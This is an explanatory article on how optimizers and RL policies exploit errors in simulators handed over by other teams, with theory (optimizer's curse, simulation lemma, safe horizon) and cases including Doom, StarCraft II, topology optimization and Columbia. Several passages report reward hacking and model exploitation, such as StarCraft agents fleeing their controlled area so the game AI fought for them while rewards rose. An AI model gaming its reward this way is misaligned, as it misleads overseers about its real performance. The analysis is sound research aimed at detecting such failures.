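# Optimizing against a simulator or world model built by another team

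## What is handed over, and between whom

Engineers often build a computer model of a machine for one purpose, and a second group later uses the model for another. Suppose a company makes a driverless vehicle that carries pallets around a warehouse. Its mechanical engineers fit a model of the brakes to low-speed test drives, and it predicts stopping distances well at those speeds. A planning group, unaware that the engineers never tested higher speeds, then uses the model in a computer search for the driving style with the shortest travel times. The search settles on fast approaches and late braking because the model underestimates stopping distances at high speed, so the real vehicle overshoots.

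The brake model is a small *world model*, which is any representation that predicts how an environment responds to actions, whether written by hand or learned from data. A *simulator* is a world model in the form of a program that runs step by step. The *builders* are the domain experts who make and supply the world model. The *optimizing team* receives it and uses it to search for the best design, plan or way of acting. The *handoff* is the transfer of the model from the builders to the optimizing team, along with any accompanying documents, checks and people.

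### Why the two teams need different things

Builders mostly want to explain how a system works or predict its behavior in ordinary operation. They check the model against measurements, most of which come from conditions in which the system already runs. The model's *intended use* is the purpose for which they built and tested it, and its *range of validity* is the set of conditions under which they have shown it to be accurate enough for that use. Errors outside that range matter little to the builders, since they seldom use the model there.

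An optimizer compares many ways of driving by their travel times in the model and selects the fastest. A short time that results from a wrong stopping distance scores the same as one achieved by good driving. If the model underestimates stopping distances at high speed, the optimizer will select driving at high speed.

Researchers found this conflict even when one team did both jobs. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named the problem, in which people fit a model to predict recorded data well, then use it to maximize a reward that played no part in the fitting. Wei, Lambert and colleagues surveyed the attempted remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and reported that a model's predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions chosen with it. A handoff makes the mismatch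 harder to fix because the two objectives belong to different people, who may not mean the same thing by "simulator".

The blog post *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* describes such a misunderstanding. Its author, a reinforcement-learning researcher, suggested starting a wireless-network project by building a simulator. A collaborator objected that modeling how radio beams reflect would be a huge research project of its own. The collaborator was picturing a near-replica of the network, good enough to train the policy that would later run the real one. The author wanted a crude sandbox for debugging the data collection, the learning algorithm and the evaluation, and planned to throw away any policy trained in it. Either simulator would have been reasonable for its purpose, but it is dangerous to build the sandbox and hand it to people who think they have the replica.

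### The vocabulary of the optimizing team

Many optimizing teams use *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods in which a program improves its behavior by trial and error. The discussion below needs only a few terms, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines in the standard way.

The *state* $s$ describes the situation at one moment: the vehicle's position, speed and load. The *action* $a$ is what the controller does next, such as pressing the brake. The *transition model* $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Reality has its own transition model, which nobody knows exactly, and a simulator contains an approximation to it. The *reward* $R(s,a)$ is a number that scores each step. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule, often a neural network, that chooses an action from what the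 controller observes. Last comes the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which makes later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$. The score of a policy is then its expected discounted total,

$$J_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the ways events might unfold when $\pi$ chooses the actions and $T$ produces the states.

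To train a policy inside a simulator, a program runs the current policy for a while, adds up the rewards, and adjusts the policy so that actions that led to higher totals become more likely. It then repeats these steps with the new policy. Training this way is attractive because it doesn't use the real machine. Many copies of the simulator can run at once, faster than real time, and a simulated crash damages nothing.

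The discount factor $\gamma$ also sets how far ahead the optimizer looks. The *effective horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still matter. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100 steps, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69. The horizon deserves attention early in a handoff, because the builders may have checked their model only one step ahead while the optimizing team relies on it for a hundred.

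### Four kinds of handoff

In the oldest arrangement, a research institute or public laboratory writes a physics simulator for its own field, and others then use it for control. EnergyPlus, for example, is a long-established program that simulates heating, cooling and energy use in buildings. *BuildingGym* (2025) presents an open-source toolbox that wraps EnergyPlus for reinforcement learning, so that building managers and AI specialists can each keep to their own specialty. Users can also swap in a different simulator, as long as it supplies observations and accepts control signals at every time step. A simulator can meet these requirements even if only the people who wrote it know where its predictions hold.

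A plant's engineers may instead supply a *digital twin*, a model of one physical system that they update with data from that system and use to guide decisions about it. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, built one for a data center's cooling system. It combines physical equations with learned components and takes in live sensor readings. Policies are trained in the twin, then tested there under expert review before they control the real equipment. They report energy savings of up to 4.09% over conventional control without breaching the data center's service agreements. They developed both the twin and the policies in a single project. When separate teams do the two jobs, the twin keeps changing after the optimizing team receives it, so a policy trained on one version may not suit a later one.

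A chemical plant simulator built for one purpose can be adapted for another. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* describes the method of the Japanese automation company Yokogawa, which starts from a plant simulator. Engineers may modify an existing one, made for analysis and training, for use in reinforcement learning. For a distillation column at the chemical company ENEOS Materials, the two firms built a new simulator from plant data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that engineers then checked the trained controller's actions against plant data and their own knowledge of the process. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had officially adopted the controller after it had run the column for almost a year. This is the companies' own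 account of a success, but it shows that people who knew the plant stayed involved after the simulator was handed over.

AI laboratories also buy *training environments*, which are another sort of world model. A training environment is the software in which an AI agent acts during training, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a travel website. It usually comes with tasks, each with a written instruction and a *grader*, the program or model that decides whether the agent's attempt succeeded. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around this market for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They found that specialized startups, older data-labeling firms and the laboratories' own staff all build such environments. Sellers do not always know how customers use their environments, which makes it hard to write down an intended use. One founder found it hard to say how much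 customers used them for reinforcement learning and how much for producing worked examples to train on.

In the remaining kind of handoff, the optimizing team receives recorded data from another group and uses it to train a *surrogate*, a fast learned model that imitates a slower simulator or a real system. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, did this with the public release of a learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The release contained code, one trained model and a file with 200 seconds of simulated walking. The file joined ten episodes without marking where each one began. The robot trotted throughout and never fell.

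The missing markers did not measurably harm prediction. The absence of falls looks more serious, because a recording of flawless walking gives a surrogate no examples of failure to learn from. Singh trained new surrogates on the file, trained walking policies inside them, and tested the policies in a separate physics simulator. At most 0.2% of episodes inside the surrogates ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes in the physics simulator. Singh thinks reinforcement learning found the region where the surrogate's errors favor the policy. More varied data did not solve the problem. Surrogates trained on 6 million new simulated steps also failed to produce a walking policy, which Singh attributes partly to two mistakes in setting up that training. The study covered one robot and one gait, and used no hardware.

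### Two gaps

All four kinds of handoff leave some difference between the model and the world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two gaps that people often confuse. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The *performance gap* is the difference between one policy's score in simulation and its score in reality.

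The reality gap has two main parts. One concerns dynamics, meaning what happens next:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim M_{\text{real}}}\Big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $M_{\text{real}}$ is the real environment and $D$ is any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In words: take states and actions as they occur in reality, compare the simulator's prediction of the next state with what really follows, and average the difference. The other part concerns perception. Controllers see sensor readings, seldom the full state, so a simulator also needs an observation model $O(\cdot\mid s)$ for what the sensors show in state $s$:

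$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim M_{\text{real}}}\Big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The performance gap belongs to a particular policy $\pi$:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|.$$

A large reality gap can produce only a small performance gap because a policy's score depends only on the states it reaches and the rewards it collects there. The warehouse brake model may be badly wrong at high speed, but that error doesn't affect a policy that always drives slowly. A simulator may also be wrong about something that doesn't affect the reward, such as motor noise. And a policy that constantly observes and corrects can compensate for moderate errors in the dynamics. For these reasons, Aljalbout and colleagues hold that replicating the real world exactly is neither achievable nor necessary. They cite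 work in which a model that was accurate mainly near high-scoring behavior worked better for control than a uniformly accurate one.

A small $G_{\text{dyn}}$ can also mislead. It is an average over states and actions that occur in reality, so if the builders estimate it from logs of ordinary operation, it can be small even when the model is very inaccurate for states and actions missing from the logs. One of Singh's surrogates predicted the test physics better than the publicly released model did at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. But the policy published with the release, which walked well in the test physics, fell in 39% of its episodes inside that surrogate and in none inside the released model. The released model had the lower prediction error only at 368 steps.

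Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, discuss a simulator of a factory heating network in Darmstadt. Engineers had calibrated it until its two-day totals for electricity and gas came within 6% and 5% of the measured values. In simulation, a learned controller supplied heat at an operating cost of 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for the existing rule-based controller. In the factory, the learned controller's cost was 8.6 cents and the rule-based controller's was 8.3. The learned controller's average shortfall from the target temperature rose from 0.9 degrees in simulation to 3.5 in the factory, while the rule-based controller's was 1.1 in both. The comparison is rough because it sets 90 simulated days beside three real ones, and the real runs began from different storage temperatures.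 Still, the simulator predicted the rule-based controller's performance fairly well and greatly overestimated the learned controller's.

The performance gap is an absolute value, so an optimizing team can't tell from it whether a controller performed better or worse in the factory than in simulation. The rule-based controller in fact performed better in the factory. The gap also doesn't measure quality, since a vehicle that never leaves its parking bay has a gap of about zero.

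### Errors in the model and errors in the reward

A policy can also disappoint when the simulator is perfect, because the reward asked for the wrong thing. If the planners reward short travel times and forget the cargo, a vehicle with flawless brakes may still arrive with crushed pallets. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) writes the score in a form that keeps the two sources of error apart:

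$$J_T(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F_T^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

$F_T^{\pi}(s,a)$ counts how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ under the transition model $T$, with later visits discounted. A wrong transition model makes these frequencies wrong, and a wrong reward assigns the wrong values to what happens. *Model exploitation* occurs when an optimizer selects a policy that scores well only because the world model is wrong. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy scores well on the stated reward without doing what its designers wanted. The paper defines the two in parallel, as cases where two policies swap ranks once the true transition model, or the true reward, replaces the false one.

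To tell a fault in the world model from a fault in the reward, the optimizing team can run the policy on the real system and compute the same reward there. If the score collapses, the fault is probably in the world model, and its builders are the people to ask. If the score holds up but customers complain, whoever wrote the reward needs to revise it. This test isn't always possible, because simulated rewards often use information that no real sensor provides, such as an exact record of every collision, as Aljalbout and colleagues note in a different context. Those rewards can't be computed outside the simulator.

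The meaning of "environment" varies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses it for everything except the reward. Barber and Denain describe an older usage that includes the reward, and companies that sell training environments don't all use the word the same way. Whether the reward is handed over with the simulator affects which team must fix a fault. The planners of the warehouse vehicle received a brake model and wrote the reward themselves. A laboratory that buys a copied website together with its tasks gets both the simulator and the reward from the seller, so the seller can be responsible for a button that behaves unlike the original as well as a grader that accepts a wrong answer.

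## Why optimization finds errors the builders never met

Suppose the planners of the warehouse vehicle use the brake model to score ten driving styles that are actually equally good. Each score is off by a random amount, as likely to be too high as too low. The planners choose the style with the highest score. It probably came first because its score was much too high, so the real vehicle will probably perform worse than they expect, even though none of the ten estimates was biased.

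### Picking the highest score

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and calculated its size. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner of three equally good options scores 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, and the winner of ten scores 1.54 too high. The same calculation gives about 2.5 for 100 options and 3.2 for 1,000.

Equal options and normal errors make the arithmetic easy, but the effect doesn't depend on them. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write $v_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ for its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best. Then

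$$\tilde v_{i^*}-v_{i^*}\;\ge\;\tilde v_{i^*}-v_{i'}\;\ge\;\tilde v_{i'}-v_{i'}.$$

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than $i'$, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. Since the estimates are unbiased, the last difference averages zero, so the winner's error, on the far left, averages zero or more.

The effect shrinks when one option really is much better than the rest, because planners then usually choose it for its real advantage. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty figures for this case, but the pattern still held. Shared errors shrink the effect too. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the planners will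 pick an option with such an estimate. If the errors always match, that chance falls to 50% and the chosen option's estimate is right on average. For example, a brake model that overrates every driving style by the same amount doesn't affect the choice among them.

The effect also grows slowly. Even with a million equally good options, the winner's score is only about 4.9 standard deviations too high. If all the errors came from the same distribution, the planners would get an inflated forecast, but the top-scoring style would still be their best bet.

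A search makes much worse choices when the errors in the scores are larger for some options than for others. Suppose 90 of 100 driving styles stay within the speeds the engineers tested, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten go faster, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. If all 100 styles are equally good, one of the ten fast ones will get the top score more than 99% of the time. If the fast styles are actually worse by 0.5, one of them will still come first about 90% of the time.

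Smith and Winkler recommend treating the estimates skeptically and combining each one with a prior expectation of its value. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes an article published a year after Smith and Winkler's that used the same kind of analysis. Ben-Haim objects that, in practice, somebody has to supply the prior probabilities. After a handoff, the builders are best placed to judge how wrong the scores might be at high speed, but they may have moved on to other work.

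### A new policy visits new states

The policy determines whether the vehicle reaches speeds the engineers never tested, and the builders haven't seen the policy. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes this problem with a helicopter. Engineers fit a model to samples from near the desired flight path. A learning program uses the model to find a controller, which then takes the helicopter into other states, where the model is poor. More test flights along the desired path wouldn't expose the fault, because the model is good there.

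*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) measured this shift in a battle game with ten heroes. A learned model of the game was well calibrated on the recorded games used to train it, but on games played by the policy that had learned inside it, the model predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as occurred. Further training inside the model cut the policy's real win rate to near zero within a few updates, at every learning rate tried, while results inside the model kept improving. Kills and deaths in real games fell along with wins because the policy was learning to stop fighting, and no measurement taken inside the model tracked this change.

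Singh measured how far policies strayed from the training data in the surrogates for the four-legged robot. The surrogates had learned from a recording that contained no falls. The states and commands that the failed policies encountered in the surrogates were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the policy published with the original model. For a policy that Singh trained in the original model, the ratio was 1.9. The optimizing side may have caused some of this, because only 12.8% of the velocity commands used in policy training were near one of the 21 commands in the recording. Even when given the true history, the surrogates predicted a real fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases.

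Updating the world model with fresh data doesn't always stop the policy from getting worse. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reproduced VLAW, a method that alternates between updating a robot's world model and improving its policy, using both new and model-generated experience. On one simulated task, the policy's success rate fell from 59% to 46% and then to 14%, with 100 test episodes at each stage. A single task is little evidence about VLAW in general, but it shows that a regularly updated model can still be wrong in ways that matter.

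### How a small error grows over many steps

The *simulation lemma*, a result from 2002, bounds how wrong a policy's score can be if the world model is nearly right at every step. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the tightest possible version of that bound.

Let $T$ be the real transition model and $T'$ the simulator's. The error per step is

$$\delta=\tfrac12\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|T(s'\mid s,a)-T'(s'\mid s,a)\big|.$$

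This is the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. If the vehicle really stops in time with probability 99% and the simulator makes it certain, the error for that state and action is 0.01. Suppose also that the simulator has the rewards right, that each reward lies between 0 and 1, and that $h=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon. The original lemma then becomes

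$$|J_T(\pi)-J_{T'}(\pi)|\;\le\;h(h-1)\,\delta.$$

The error in the predicted total reward can grow roughly with the square of the horizon $h$, because the simulator can go wrong at any of about $h$ steps, and each error can distort the rewards of the $h$ or so steps that follow.

With $\delta=0.01$ and a horizon of 100 steps, the bound is 99. No policy can score more than 100, so the bound rules out almost nothing. Lobel and Parr traced the weakness to the original proof, which lets the simulator misplace another $\delta$ of probability at every step until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead followed the share on which simulator and reality still agree, which is at least $(1-\delta)^t$ after $t$ steps. Their bound is

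$$B=\frac{h(h-1)\,\delta}{1+(h-1)\,\delta},$$

or about 50 in the same example. Nobody can improve on it without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr also constructed two environments whose scores differ by exactly this much.

This bound covers one fixed policy. An optimizer can lose up to twice as much, because the simulator's estimate may be too low by $B$ for the truly best policy and too high by $B$ for the one the optimizer picks. In the example, that doubled bound is more than 99 points out of 100, so a simulator that is 99% right at every step can provide almost no guarantee about a policy chosen for its results over 100 steps.

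### When the model ranks policies the wrong way round

An optimizing team can live with wrong scores as long as the better policy still scores higher. That is why *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation as a swap in rank. Formally, two transition models $T$ and $T'$ are *exploitable*, for a given reward and a given set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

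$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi).$$

For the warehouse vehicle, $\pi$ might brake early and $\pi'$ late. Early braking is better in reality but worse in the simulator.

The paper proves that such pairs are almost unavoidable when the set of policies is large enough. A policy here is a table of probabilities, one for each action in each state. A set of policies contains an *open subset* if it includes some policy and every policy that differs from it only slightly. On any such set, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

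The proof uses small adjustments to a policy. If the direction that raises the simulated score fastest differs from the one that raises the real score fastest, some adjustment raises the simulated score and lowers the real one. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction then give an inverted pair, two policies that the two models rank in opposite orders. If the fastest directions agree at every policy in the open subset, they agree everywhere, because each score is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's probabilities. The two models would then rank all policies the same way.

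The theorem still applies if a team considers only good policies, because it also covers the set of all policies that score within some margin of the best. It doesn't cover a shortlist of ten hand-written policies, or a family of policies that differ only in one setting, such as cruising speed, because neither contains an open subset. Inversions can still occur there, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them. For the same reason, it may not cover a small neural network with fewer adjustable weights than the table has free entries.

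The paper also connects exploitation to reward hacking, in one direction only: every case of exploitation has a matching case of reward hacking. If a wrong transition model reverses the ranking of two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, a second reward function can always reverse the same ranking while the environment stays fixed, by rewarding whatever $\pi'$ does more often than $\pi$ and penalizing whatever it does less often.

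Changing the reward can reverse the ranking of two policies even when no error in the physics could. Suppose one reward gives a point for each left turn and another gives a point for each right turn. A policy that always turns left scores higher than one that always turns right under the first reward, and lower under the second. Both rewards depend only on the actions, so an error in the physics can't change either ranking.

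### A safe horizon

Many inversions are too small to matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and counts an inversion only if each model prefers its own favorite by more than $\varepsilon$. If both preferences exceed $\varepsilon$, the simulator's errors on the two policies must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. Lobel and Parr's bound limits each error to $B$, so no such inversion can exist while $B\le\varepsilon$. Setting $B$ equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for the number of steps gives a limit, which the paper calls the *safe horizon*:

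$$H=\tfrac12\left(1+\varepsilon+\sqrt{\tfrac{4\varepsilon}{\delta}+(1-\varepsilon)^2}\,\right).$$

Here $H$ is the longest effective horizon, in steps, at which the guarantee holds for every set of policies. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is measured in total discounted reward, with each step's reward between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is the error per step defined above.

With $\varepsilon=1$ the formula reduces to $1+1/\sqrt{\delta}$. An error of $\delta=0.01$ gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. The builders would have to make their simulator a hundred times more accurate to lengthen the optimizing team's safe horizon about ninefold.

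The poor return comes partly from holding the tolerance at one point, which is about 9% of the highest possible score at a horizon of 11 steps but only 1% at 101. If the team instead tolerates inversions worth a tenth of the highest possible score at any horizon, the same bound allows about 12 steps at $\delta=0.01$ and about 1,100 at $\delta=0.0001$. The two teams should agree on how large a mistake they can accept before they argue about accuracy.

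### Whether training finds the inversion

The theorem shows only that the set contains an inverted pair. Training may not end at the wrong member of such a pair, and the difference may be too small to notice.

The safe horizon is also a worst case. The example that attains it has two buttons and a state that gives a reward. The first button is harmless and the second carries a small risk of losing the reward permanently, but the simulator has them reversed. Few simulators have errors this unfavorable. The paper also gives two milder examples with three states and a horizon of ten steps. In one, $\delta$ was 0.81 and the largest inversion was 0.66 points. In the other, $\delta$ was only 0.64, but the largest inversion was 4.35 points. The bound was above 8 for both. So the size of a simulator's error is a poor guide to how much an optimizer can gain from it.

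Builders would struggle to measure $\delta$ because it is the largest error over all states and actions, including untested ones. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, and the paper leaves continuous ones to future work. This limits its use for physics simulators. If a deterministic simulator puts the vehicle one millimeter from where it really stops, the two positions count as entirely different states, so $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon for $\varepsilon=1$ is two steps. The formula shows how accuracy trades against horizon, but an engineer can't use it to calculate a safe horizon for a brake model.

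In experiments, training finds the inversion only sometimes. *Dream-MPC* (2026) checked for exploitation in a method that plans a short way ahead in a learned model and replans at every step. On a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, predicted and actual returns differed little across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the short horizon and replanning, which fits the theory, but warns that models of other environments may be less accurate. Policies trained in simulators have also worked on real hardware, including a fusion device.

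*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems. In one, agents were supposed to learn to fight small battles in a research environment built on top of the commercial game StarCraft II. Rewards rose during training, and the researchers thought all was well. When they watched the games, they found that the agents were running out of the area in which the research software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently on their behalf. The flaw was in the connection between the research software and the game, and the researchers fixed it by changing what happened at the boundary. A collection of anecdotes can't show how often such things happen, because people rarely write up the runs in which nothing went wrong.

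### Checkerboards in structural design

Engineers met this problem well before anyone trained neural networks inside simulators. In *topology optimization*, a program divides a space into small cells and selects which to fill, often to make the stiffest structure from a fixed amount of material. It scores each design by finite element analysis, which assumes a simple pattern of movement within each cell and calculates how the whole structure deforms.

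These searches often produce regions that are checkerboards of solid and empty cells. *STORX* (2026), which presents an open-source program for such design work, describes the patterns as impossible to manufacture and attributes them to the analysis. With the usual four-cornered cells, the calculation greatly overestimates the stiffness of a checkerboard. Few engineers would draw a bracket as a checkerboard, so engineers could use the same analysis on ordinary parts for years without meeting this error.

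*Robust topology optimization using a posteriori error estimator* (2017) shows why an optimizer is drawn to it. Let $\Phi(k)$ be the true compliance of design $k$, meaning how far it gives way under its load, so that a lower number is better. Let $\Phi_h(k)$ be the compliance that the finite element program calculates, $u$ the true deformation and $u_h$ the calculated one. Then

$$\Phi_h(k)=\Phi(k)-\|u(k)-u_h(k)\|_a^2,$$

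where the last term is the squared error, measured as energy. The error always makes the design look better than it is. An optimizer that minimizes $\Phi_h$ gains as much from one more unit of squared error as from one less unit of real compliance. No luck is involved, unlike with the ten driving styles, so the program will find the same false stiffness every time it runs.

An engineer would normally check a result like this by repeating the calculation with smaller elements. *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator* (2017) did so for a checkerboard that had looked good with 8,192 elements. Its score got worse as the elements got smaller, which showed that something was wrong. But the estimated error barely changed even with 256 times as many elements, because the solution behaves badly at so many points in the design that the calculation converges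 very slowly. The same check is enough to verify an ordinary bracket, but for a design chosen by the optimizer it could only show that there was a problem.

Engineers can repair the model, for instance by using several elements in each cell, or they can restrict the search. *STORX* restricts the search with a filter that averages the density of neighboring cells, which prevents very fine patterns.

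### An agent that beat its model of a game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a video game based on Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game.

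The first step was to record 10,000 games of random play. One neural network learned to compress each frame into a short list of numbers. A second learned to predict the next list and whether the player would die. A very small controller then learned to survive inside these predictions, through an evolutionary search that favored the settings with which it survived longest.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all during some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that put it out. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. They had also let the controller read the second network's internal state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

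To make it harder for the controller to exploit the model's errors, they adjusted the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's predictions are. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
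| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers with near-perfect scores inside the model did slightly worse than chance outside it.

The top row is probably not a case of exploitation, although it looks like the most dramatic one. *World Models* (2018), a longer version of the paper, explains that at a temperature of 0.10 the monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does. Almost any policy then gets a near-perfect score, so the search has nothing to learn from. Unsurprisingly, the resulting policy plays about as well as a random player. By the definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, exploitation requires the model to invert a ranking, which it can't do if it gives every policy the same score. The extinguished fireballs are a better example because the search found particular movements that worked only inside the model.

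Raising the temperature, which added randomness, helped up to a point, after which the predicted game became too hard to learn from. Scores inside the model fell with every increase in temperature, so they couldn't be used to find that point. Ha and Schmidhuber identified 1.15 as the best setting only because they could test in the real game.

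## How assumptions were lost in four documented failures

Ha and Schmidhuber built their model of the game themselves, so they knew what had gone into it and could test each controller in the real game. A team using another team's model may have neither advantage. Official inquiries into three spaceflight failures traced how knowledge about a model or software was lost between teams. None of the three involved an automatic optimizer, so they show how assumptions are lost but not how a search exploits the resulting errors. The market for mortgage securities before 2008 comes closer to exploitation, because the people who put deals together could run the rating agencies' models and change the deals to suit those models.

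### A damage equation and a large piece of foam

About 81 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers had to judge whether the damage would let hot gas into the wing when the shuttle returned. Analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, used Crater, an equation that predicts how deep a projectile goes into the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside.

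According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers derived the original equation in 1966 for the impacts of tiny meteoroids and adapted it to the tiles between 1979 and 1985. They used it mostly on launch day, to judge whether ice falling from the tank could do harm. The equation is

$$p=\frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}},$$

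where $p$ is the depth of penetration. $L$, $d$ and $\rho_P$ are the projectile's length, diameter and density. $V$ is the part of its speed directed into the tile, and $V^*$ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the tile's strength and density.

Crater's builders knew the range in which the equation worked. They had tested it on single tiles, using pieces of ice and foam no larger than 3 cubic inches. They tried nothing larger because they didn't believe larger debris could hit the shuttle. Within that range Crater overestimated the damage, so engineers called it conservative. The board wrote that its precision outside that range is unknown.

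The foam that hit Columbia had a volume of about 1,200 cubic inches (20 liters), 400 times that of the largest test piece. The analysts worked from a larger estimate and believed the ratio was 640. The values they entered for the foam's density, speed and length-to-diameter ratio were all within the equation's limits, but the diameter was 6 inches and the maximum was 2. For a projectile of a given shape, the equation scales penetration depth in proportion to diameter, so it returns a plausible number for a piece of any size.

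Boeing had recently moved responsibility for Crater from Huntington Beach, California, to Houston, and this was the first mission the Houston team handled alone. Nextgov's *Board blasts shuttle analysis* noted that the engineer who ran the equation had used it only twice before. According to the board's chapter on the flight, which Spaceflight Now republished, the new team didn't yet understand the theory behind Crater as well as a more senior team would. It also made too little use of the Huntington Beach engineers, partly because of the contracts that governed the move. The chapter doesn't blame the training, which interviews after the accident suggested was good.

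Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The analysts discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small projectiles and had no term for the dense, strong layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were true, but the analysts had no test or theory to show that Crater would still overestimate the damage from a piece of this size. The description "conservative" had been passed to Houston with the equation, and the analysts applied it outside the limits within which it was true.

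The front edge of the wing needed a separate analysis because it is made of a hard carbon composite instead of tiles. The analysts used a similar equation, which engineers had checked in 1984 against small ice projectiles. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. One of the calculated foam paths hit the front edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. They had not calculated this limit, which exactly matched the angle at which they needed to rule out penetration.

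The front edge of the wing failed, and Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven people aboard. Investigators later fired foam at samples of the front edge, causing damage that ranged from cracks to a hole of 16 by 17 inches. The more serious extrapolation was therefore from ice to foam on the front edge, which was made of a different material from the tiles, and accounts that dwell on the tile equation miss it.

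Another handoff took place inside NASA on January 24. At seven in the morning, the analysts briefed the manager who would pass on their results. They stressed that they didn't know exactly where the foam had struck, and that it was hundreds of times larger than the standard piece in Boeing's database. An hour later, the manager summarized their work aloud for the team in charge of the mission, without their charts. The manager described Crater as the official tool and mentioned a lot of uncertainty about the size of the debris, where it hit and at what angle. But the manager didn't mention that nobody had tested the equation on anything so large, so the answer might be wrong even with perfect inputs.

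Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* reports that nobody fully presented the assumptions and their uncertainties at either meeting. A fuller account might not have changed the decision. NASA staff had already made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, and the mission's leaders had decided not to get any. The accident led NASA to write a standard for models and simulations, but the board held that the agency's culture and structure had as much to do with the loss as the foam did.

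### Thruster data in the wrong units

The navigators of Mars Climate Orbiter, a NASA weather satellite for Mars, did not know that the units of their data were wrong, whereas Columbia's analysts knew that their debris was too large for the equation. The contractor Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft in Denver and ran its systems in flight, while a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California worked out its path.

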